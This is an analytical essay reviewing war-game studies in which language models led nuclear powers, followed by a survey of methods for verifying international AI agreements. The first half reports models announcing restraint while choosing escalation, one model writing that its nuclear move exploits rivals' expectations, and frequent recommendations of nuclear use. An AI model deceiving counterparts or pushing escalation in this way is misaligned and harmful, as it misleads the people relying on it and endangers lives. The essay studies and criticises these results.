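### How Payne's games worked

Payne thought these studies were too short to show how rivals learn about each other, so he designed longer games. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their developers have since replaced all three with newer models. Each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had the better nuclear force and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21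 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model first assessed the crisis and how honest its rival had been, then forecast the rival's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and ground war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a score hidden from the models, such as 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

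After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, and a big enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a state that held back while its rival escalated still lost territory. The program also caused accidents. When a model chose a nuclear option, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an option up to three steps higher, and it disclosed the change only to the affected side. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, wrongly attributes this figure to the models' own errors.

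### Nuclear use and broken promises

The table shows how far each model went in its 14 games.

| Share of games in which the model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threats against cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

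GPT-5.2 reached the top level twice, both times because an accident raised a lower choice. Gemini chose it once on purpose.

At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may be slightly too high, because it counts every option scored 450 or more, including two that threaten cities without firing anything. King's College London also gives 95 per cent in its summary, but for threats of nuclear strikes. Either way, the models treated battlefield nuclear weapons as another step in a war and were reluctant only to destroy cities.

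No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne finds this alarming, and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. A simpler explanation is that the scoring gave territory to whoever escalated further, so a model trying to win had almost nothing to gain from a concession. A real leader who made one might get a ceasefire, an ally's support or a way out of the crisis in return.

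Nuclear threats and strikes made the other side back down only 14 to 25 per cent of the time, depending on which actions Payne counts.

Claude's actions matched its announcements 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude's low-level actions matched 84 per cent of the time, but 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious ones went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it when the stakes are high. But part of the pattern probably comes from his scale. He counts an action as matching if it falls within 50 points of the announcement. At the bottom of the scale, a model could announce limited sanctions (20) and order artillery fire and air strikes (60), and the action would still count as matching. Most nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so a one-step difference usually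 counts as a mismatch.

A rival also needs to know how often a mild announcement is followed by a severe act, which these percentages don't show. Suppose a model takes 80 mild actions, all after mild announcements, and 20 severe ones, 13 of them after mild announcements. A rival that believes every mild announcement will be right 80 times out of 93, or about six times in seven, but it may lose the war when it is wrong.

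### The effect of a deadline

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four games it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. The median of its highest scores rose from 175 to 900. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

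Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and be dangerous in another. He is right, but the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference, because his scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, a nuclear attack was imminent and failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, the rival was planning to overthrow the government. To separate the effect of the deadline from that of the threat, someone would have to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

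### Prediction and deception in one game

One example of prediction in practice comes from a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which used the scenario about the overthrow of the government and had a limit of 20 turns. GPT-5.2 was behind on territory as the limit approached.

| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | The same |
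| 18 | A nuclear threat against the enemy's forces | A large conventional offensive |
| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes | The same, which an accident turned into strategic nuclear war |

Before turn 19, Gemini forecast that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack. It wrote that GPT-5.2 habitually said more than it did, and that fear of Gemini's nuclear superiority would hold it back. This was a reasonable reading of the record, and it fitted turn 18 perfectly. But Gemini did not allow for how the approaching deadline changed its rival's incentives. As Rosato warns, past conduct is a guide to the future only while circumstances stay the same.

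GPT-5.2's strike looks more like an example of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack than a deception planned 18 turns in advance. Payne describes it as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing, that turn 19 would decide its position for turn 20, and that it had to match a large nuclear move it expected from Gemini. It also announced the strikes truthfully, although under Payne's detailed rules Gemini could not see the announcement until the turn was over.

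Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, describes a clearer case of deception by Claude. The model announced conventional action but launched a nuclear escalation instead, writing that its rivals probably expected more restraint and that the move "exploits that miscalculation". The text contains a forecast of what the rivals believe and a plan for using that belief against them. This is deception in a practical sense, whether or not a model has intentions. However, Payne's design invited it. Models had to submit an announcement and an action separately at every turn, which is a strong hint that the two may differ.

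The written reasons also may not have caused the choices. Payne had each model write its assessment and forecast before choosing, so it could have drawn on them. But in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its restraint was failing and then continued to show restraint.

### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched.

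They suspect that the game's goal caused the escalation more than the model's character did. They admit they can't be sure, because they ran each version only a few times and their players could write any move they liked, whereas Payne's had to pick from a list. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the game sets a goal and whether it offers a list of moves. These runs would be cheap, and should come before any broad claim that language models are warlike. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

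Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training material. Models learn from public writing on nuclear strategy, which focuses on threats and resolve and contains little about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts rarely appear in the training data. The argument is plausible but hard to test without access to that data. It is also compatible with League and Dawson's argument, since giving a model a goal might bring out what it had learned from these texts.

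Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce the escalation. They reran Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored every action from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear attack. They tested two kinds of change that any user could make: lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

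| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. Asking about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, but there had been only about six across all ten simulations, or 0.08 per country per simulation.

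Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results don't establish this. If 50 words can make a model much calmer, 50 other words, perhaps from an official who wants forceful options, could presumably make it more aggressive. The study also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. A model that always recommends patience would score well in the study but give bad advice to a government facing an aggressor, because under the deterrence model, concessions embolden aggressors.

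### The same question in Japanese

A model's advice can also depend on the language it works in. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a game. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. If it launches, it destroys its rival and wins, and no one can retaliate. The prompt describes Alpha's leaders as expecting to win and doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

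He ran each version 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch at these rates.

| Alpha's position | In English | In Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing, and can win only by launching | 97% | 90% |
| Level with its rival | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily without launching | 40% | 0% |

When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of runs in English but only 13 per cent in Japanese. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs regardless of language. Japanese seems to have increased reluctance to launch only in models that already had some.

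To find out why, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The language of the prompt mattered much less. In Japanese, the model often brought up moral costs that were not in the prompt. In English too, Claude launched less often when it used moral words (one of 13 runs) than when it did not (11 of 17). Touchent suggests that the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki has shaped the vocabulary of Japanese writing, though he could not examine the training data.

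A seemingly irrelevant instruction sharply increased the rate of nuclear launches, which is more worrying than the main result. When Alpha was winning, the model launched in 40 per cent of runs with the ordinary English prompt, but in 93 per cent when it was also told to reason in English, which it was presumably doing anyway. Switching languages would not be a dependable safeguard, since Gemini Pro 3.1 went from 53 per cent in English to 100 per cent in both French and Portuguese.

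### A benchmark for nuclear advice

The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from CSIS and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions. They put each question five times to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3). Half of the scenarios were about escalation in a crisis. The others were about whether to build nuclear weapons, whether to stop another state from building them, and whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement.

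In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of answers. Averaged over the models, this share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different doctrines, and the models sometimes referred to them.

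The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might add or remove a nuclear threat. But consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

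The arms control questions matter most for diplomacy between rivals, but the answers are hard to interpret because the models could only cooperate or refuse. GLM refused 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 69 per cent, though these refusals may not reflect hostility to agreements. When Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample with "none of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Arms control negotiators spend their time on such conditions, so a model that refuses an unconditional agreement may be giving the same advice as a cautious diplomat.

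### One model in three studies

All three of the 2026 studies that used fixed options included GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Six games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Eight games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Told to win, no retaliation possible, in English | 100% of answers |
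| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The figures are not directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in a game but only one when it answers a single question. The extra chances explain only part of the difference. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use in each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 20 per cent of such games, not in all of them.

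GPT-5.2 therefore has no single propensity to use nuclear weapons that a government could check before buying it. Officials would have to test the exact system they planned to use, with its instructions and documents, on the kinds of questions they expected to ask. They would also have to retest each new version, because results for the models in these studies may not hold for their successors.

None of the studies could give a model anything to lose. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar Jacobs quotes, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. Players in human war games don't face death either, but they have families and careers, and they know what a burned city looks like. Payne adds that the historical record may be too short to show how people would behave under the worst pressure, since no crisis between great powers has yet led to nuclear use. Panda and Reddie go furthest,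 arguing that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war.

### Whether AI can help leaders judge a rival

Payne thinks the models were good at reading each other. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's action 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. On his scale, 50 points is half the range from peace to all-out conventional war. A fair test would compare these forecasts with the rule that a rival will repeat its last move. Unlike any government, the models knew every option open to the rival and learned exactly what it had done after each turn. They also had to judge only the rival's next step, as Thompson did in the Cuban missile crisis.

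Even so, a machine that tracks what a rival has said and done could be useful. Chamberlain's Cabinet might have benefited from a neutral list of Hitler's broken promises. The danger is that a pattern can hold for many turns and then fail on the one that matters, as it did for Gemini. As with RYaN, the record contains too few such turning points for a machine to learn from.

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue that AI can complement human empathy in a nuclear crisis but cannot replace it. Payne's games offer some support for both claims. In one, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to attack, and it chose to de-escalate. This is very close to what Booth and Wheeler call security dilemma sensibility, and a leader might welcome an adviser that raised the possibility. In another game, Claude described a dangerous spiral just as clearly but still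 ordered multiple nuclear strikes, because backing down might make it look weak.

Empathy also helps partly because the other side can see it. Reagan's liking for Gorbachev helped the two men deal with each other because each could see that the other was taking a political risk. A model takes no such risk, and a rival would have no reason to find its sympathy reassuring. A model could still help a leader prepare by describing how a proposal would look to the other government. Perspective-taking experiments with people have had mixed results, which is a reason to test this use before relying on it.

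James Johnson, of the University of Aberdeen, is more worried about the people who take the advice, and argues that AI may erode the judgement it is supposed to support. In Payne's summary of part of his case, machines shorten the time for decisions and their reasoning is hard to inspect, so the careful signalling that keeps a crisis under control could break down. Automation bias would make this worse. The instability that Jensen and colleagues found makes the concern more concrete, because a leader who sees one confident answer cannot tell how easily the model might have given another. Asking the same question several times and showing the leader all the answers would partly remedy this, but it would take longer, and people who use AI for speed may not wait.

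Johnson's argument is hard to prove from these studies because none of them paired a person with a model. League and Dawson want war games to do this because they think teams of people and machines will probably make future decisions. Such games could also test the opposite possibility, that a group of advisers would be less likely to settle on an explanation too soon if a model kept raising one they didn't welcome.

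According to an argument from Harvard's Belfer Center, a state may start to hide its aims if AI makes its behaviour predictable. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was easy to predict because it nearly always held back, and its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. A real state in that position would try to become harder to predict, even if it had no hostile plans.

Hiding would also make reassurance harder. As with the search for secret training runs, finding nothing is good evidence only if the system would probably have found something that was there. Once a rival had learned which signs the system looks for and how to hide them, finding nothing would no longer reassure anyone. A state with peaceful aims would then have to offer evidence that its rival could check for itself, while still hiding other things from that rival's machines.

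## Technical studies of verifying agreements on AI

How much evidence a state could offer about its AI depends on what it has promised. A very large training run, the process that creates a new model, uses thousands of chips for months, so outsiders have some chance of finding them. A nuclear launch decision may take only a few minutes in a closed room, where outsiders can't observe it. The table roughly ranks four possible promises from easiest to hardest to check.

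| Promise | What a rival could examine | Prospects for checking it |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Chips, data centres, electricity use, computing records | Fair, after several years of engineering |
| No wide use of a model until it passes agreed tests | The same, plus every copy of the model | Weaker, because a model is a file that can run in small, scattered places |
| Limits on autonomy in weapons | Tests, exercises, behaviour in battle | Poor, because an update can change what a weapon does |
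| A person decides on any nuclear launch | Doctrine, command posts, exercises | Very poor, because real and nominal control look alike |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, similarly argues that states could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons would probably face severe political obstacles.

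*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six ways of checking how states use large numbers of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon various methods could be ready. Both are design studies that explain how a verification system might work and how a cheating state might defeat it, but nobody has yet run such a system between rival states.

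### Six layers of checks

Inspectors would need to establish whether a state's declared computing jobs happened as it described them, whether those jobs followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether the state has data centres it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose whichever route inspectors monitor least well. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a state that wants to cheat will hide a data centre, and the higher detection rate at declared sites will do little to deter it.

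| Layer | What it observes | How a state might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code, data and models that a chip runs | Extract the chip's secret key, or exploit a flaw or a back door |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | Encrypt the traffic, or keep the work among chips that no tap covers |
| Power and other physical sensors | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Hide a small job within the margin of error |
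| Whistleblowers | What staff know and choose to report | Use a small, carefully vetted team |
| Interviews with staff | What staff reveal without meaning to | Rehearse a false story |
| National intelligence | Messages, computer systems and human sources | Run good counterintelligence |

The chips themselves provide the clearest evidence of how they are used. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could sign a record of every job. But a rival may have designed or made the chip, and even friendly manufacturers make mistakes. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million Nvidia H100 AI chips would cost about $120 billion.

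Taps and sensors avoid some of this problem because they are separate devices, simple enough for both sides to take apart and examine. Inspectors can't learn from a power sensor what a job was for, so they would combine it with a second check. The state would keep a log of each job, with snapshots of the model along the way, and inspectors would re-run random segments on other machines to see whether the results match. They would then compare the confirmed jobs with the total work the sensors recorded.

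Suppose a data centre runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days. Inspectors confirm jobs that account for 90 per cent of this, but can't tell whether the rest was inefficiency or a secret project. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, the unconfirmed tenth could have supplied 6 × 10^24 operations. That gap hardly matters if the limit is 10^27 operations per training run, but it could hide six violations if the limit is 10^24.

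The layers of verification support each other mainly because they fail for different reasons. A state that has broken the security of its chips still has to make its electricity use match its false records, and the engineers who helped with the cheating know about it and could reveal it.

### Looking for a hidden data centre

Suppose Norra and Sund agree to limit any training run to 10^25 operations, and Norra secretly sets up a data centre to break the agreement. The number of chips it must hide depends on the limit. The table uses the same chip speed as before. Its limits come from draft agreements collected in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

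| Limit on one training run | Time to reach it with 100,000 chips | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 7 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 10^25 operations | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9½ months |
| 10^27 operations | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years |

Norra chooses 10,000 chips, so it needs about four weeks of computing. Sund's best chance is to find the site during construction, before the computing begins.

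Sund starts with satellites, which Baker and colleagues treat as a supplement to their six layers. Norra's site would draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment on a fairly small building. This would look odd, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones. An automated classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite pictures but missed all four below that size, and Norra's site is right at that threshold. If Norra puts the chips in a working paper mill, the mill's own cooling and steady electricity use could disguise them.

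Norra might also consider hiding a data center on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that power and cooling would be manageable there, but repairs would not. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, Norra's 10,000 chips would have about five a day, and nobody could reach them to fix even a loose cable. Norra would also need steel pressure hulls and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay power cables. Sund could watch the shipyards and track the ships. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely.

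The layer inside the chips could stop Norra if its chips needed a regularly renewed licence to keep working, so Norra would look for older chips without this feature. Taps and sensors would record nothing in the paper mill, because nobody has installed any there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which designs such a tap, explicitly excludes undeclared chips from its scope.

Sund's best technical clue may be a gap in Norra's declared stock. Suppose Norra has registered 500,000 chips and moved 10,000 of them to the mill. If inspectors pick 150 serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will be missing. This check is cheap and needs no new technology, but it works only if the hidden chips had been registered before they were moved.

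The remaining way to detect a secret project is through the people who know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people know about the mill and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one will. With 30 people the chance falls to 26 per cent, and Norra will choose them carefully, which could lower it further. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would let a secret project manage with fewer people, though it would still need builders and electricians. Interviews might catch a worker in a contradiction. Sund's spies could work without Norra's permission, but Sund might be unable to show anyone else what they found without exposing them.

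Suppose satellites have a 20 per cent chance of finding the mill, and the chip audit, the staff and the spies each have a 40 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 83 per cent. But a security service strict enough to silence the staff may also keep out the spies. If the staff and the spies both fail, the chance falls to 52 per cent. The six layers therefore back each other up less against a hidden site than against cheating at a declared one, because two of them have nothing to measure at a hidden site and three depend on what people reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to be the first layer to fail as sites get smaller. They think a state that tried seriously could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though 100,000 would be difficult.

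### Confirming a fact without learning the secret

Sund wants to know whether a training run at Norra's declared sites broke the rules, and Norra wants to keep its training methods secret from Sund. Cryptography and guarded buildings can largely satisfy both states.

Norra computes a digital fingerprint of its models, data and logs and gives it to Sund. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals practically nothing about the files, but any change to them would produce a different string, so Norra can't swap the files later. Sund then chooses some segments of the work at random, and Norra takes the matching files to a small computing centre that both countries guard. The machines there check the files against the fingerprint, re-run the segments and report only whether Norra passed. Sund can trust the result because it supplies and secures the machines, and Norra can be confident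 that its files stay in the building because it controls everything that leaves.

The sample can be small. If Norra has falsified 5 per cent of its segments, re-running 60 segments chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, whether there are ten thousand segments or a million.

Norra might also leave a job out of its logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture the traffic of a group of chips for later checking. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also separates collecting evidence from judging it. Neither country then has to trust a complicated chip made by the other, but guards and inspectors must make sure the taps are wired correctly.

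In principle, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could replace the guarded building. However, existing methods can take hundreds of seconds to prove a single answer from a model with billions of parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a check that requires less computation, in which the operator commits to a record of the model's internal steps and reveals a few randomly chosen entries. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that protected areas inside chips are much faster than full proofs but require trust in the manufacturer, which would be difficult for the United States and China to accept.

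*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an auditor could send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared job, but the auditor learns nothing about what that job is.

These methods ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets, because inspectors learn little from a pass-or-fail answer except whether a state is complying. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 16 trillion bits, and a million yes-or-no answers would reveal at most a million bits, so inspectors could not steal the model this way. But a single answer can reveal something valuable, such as whether the model can find submarines, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance.

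The new methods protect the information in data centres' computers much better than they protect the computers themselves, because the location of data centres is harder to keep secret. Baker and colleagues consider location less sensitive than the models, and point out that the superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. But missile silos were built to withstand attack, whereas data centres are ordinary buildings. If governments plan to deter each other by sabotage, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, they could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

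False alarms are another danger. A cluster that breaks down several times a day will produce many logs that don't match its records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating. It recommends testing the system to learn which faults are common, and agreeing beforehand on how an investigation would proceed from a small discrepancy to a finding of guilt.

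### How much of this exists

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 how long it would take to design and install different methods.

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners, with inspectors counting the chips | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| Locating a chip by timing its replies to distant servers | 2 to 4 years |
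| Seals and casings that show whether someone has tampered with a chip | 1 to 5 years |
| A secure processor attached to each AI chip that can enforce rules | 2 to 5 years |

Scher and Thiergart made these estimates quickly and had low confidence in them. The estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Intelligence agencies already exist, and whistleblower schemes could start soon. The low-tech methods would require the most access, because they make up for missing technology by sending inspectors into buildings.

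Engineering has moved slowly since then. In 2024, one philanthropic fund gave $4.1 million for research on secure processors, a tiny fraction of the cost of the chips they would monitor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged that such processors still needed research and development. It found no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run before it could start. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* calls for demonstrations and pilot projects, and lists basic open questions, such as whether a signal split off from an optical cable would need amplifying.

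*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports the closest thing to a trial that year, a bench test that measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use of a model, and work unrelated to AI. In some runs, the researchers hid training inside what they had declared as ordinary use. Tests of verification should include this kind of cheating, but a real inspection would have to cover thousands of chips at once, in a building run by a government with years to practise hiding things.

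In a small trial of confidential testing, the UK AI Security Institute used protected areas inside chips to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. The trial shows that the method is practical, but because all the participants wanted it to work, it does not show that the method would survive an attack by a hostile state.

### Chips that nobody has registered

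Smuggling is the obvious objection to a scheme based on counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as Norra needed.

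Most of those million chips may not have been smuggled, since small companies have little reason to publicise what they own. But the figure may also understate the problem, because a chip's owner can be known when its location is not. Epoch AI could place only 15 per cent of the chips in particular buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. A government working with one of its own companies might hide chips even if everyone knows who owns them.

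New chips are much easier to track than those already in circulation. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and one company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Governments could register each chip as it leaves the factory, so the unregistered stock would stop growing and gradually wear out. For chips already in circulation, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for inspections of suspicious sites and protection for whistleblowers, but leaves most of the searching to the parties' own intelligence services.

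Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than buildings for the same reason. A large number of unregistered chips would seriously weaken an agreement at the start, but less so each year after that, as long as the chips' owners could not find better ways to use them.

### Training with fewer chips

States could probably hide the training of a dangerous AI model as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

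A state could also divide the work among smaller sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could act as one large data centre if they exchanged data efficiently, and each would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. A government determined to cheat could afford this even if it raised the cost by 30 per cent.

For chips that inspectors know about, Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips. Groups training a model together must share updates to the whole model, whereas groups answering questions need to send only text. If the updates for a large model come to 2 trillion bytes and each group has a connection of one gigabit a second, one exchange takes about four and a half hours. Ordinary training might need 50,000 exchanges, which would take 25 years.

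But newer methods exchange updates less often. A state that needed only 100 exchanges could finish them in less than three weeks. Inspectors could respond by cutting the connection to 10 megabits a second, so that the 100 exchanges would take five years. The connection could still carry about 200,000 words a second, but the chips would be nearly useless for video. This limit would work for now, but inspectors would have to revise it whenever training methods improved, and it wouldn't affect chips they hadn't found.

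Another reply is that the most capable models will continue to need the most chips, because whoever has more chips can also use the better methods. Monitoring could then stay focused on large sites if an agreement covered only the leading models, but it would have to extend to smaller and smaller sites if the agreement were meant to stop anyone from ever reaching a particular ability. The draft treaty already calls for monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100s. States could also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a restriction. Verification would still be difficult because researchers are harder to count than chips and a good idea may need few experiments.

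This objection is stronger than the one about smuggling, because the problem it raises gets worse with time. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before the abilities spread.

### Limits on using a model

A finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train, so limits on its use are harder to check than limits on training. If an agreement forbids wide use of a model until it passes safety tests, inspectors can compare fingerprints to confirm that the model in use is the one they tested. But they must also know about every copy, and one could be running in another building or country.

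Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights in a few heavily guarded data centres from the start of training. If nobody can take a copy out, inspectors have to monitor only those sites. The weights would need protection against the world's best intelligence services, and against the owner's own government if it wanted to cheat. If a copy were taken out, monitoring the original sites would prove little about how people were using the model.

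The six layers are designed to verify uses that occupy thousands of chips for months, such as offering a model to millions of customers. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale use might be dangerous too. The power used by a few dozen copies of a model that could plan cyberattacks would fall within a power sensor's margin of error.

### Promises about military software

Limits on military AI are even harder to verify. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls them "fundamentally unverifiable", even with very intrusive inspections. AI development happens indoors, where satellites cannot see it. Inspectors would have to read the code actually running on a computer to know what it was doing, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose.

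Even if a weapon's code complies with an agreement when inspected, an army can update it after the inspectors leave. In a data centre, monitors could stay and watch for such changes. An army would be unlikely to let a rival's monitoring device stay inside its weapons, because the device might reveal when they were ready to fire or give the rival a way to disable them. Nor could it promise not to update the software, since it has to fix faults and respond to new kinds of jamming. The methods that confirm facts about a training run are therefore much less useful for weapons.

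Autonomy is also a matter of degree. A drone that a person steers and one that chooses its own targets can have the same body, cameras and computer. If a drone keeps pursuing targets after jamming cuts its radio link, this suggests it can act alone, but such evidence is available only after fighting has started.

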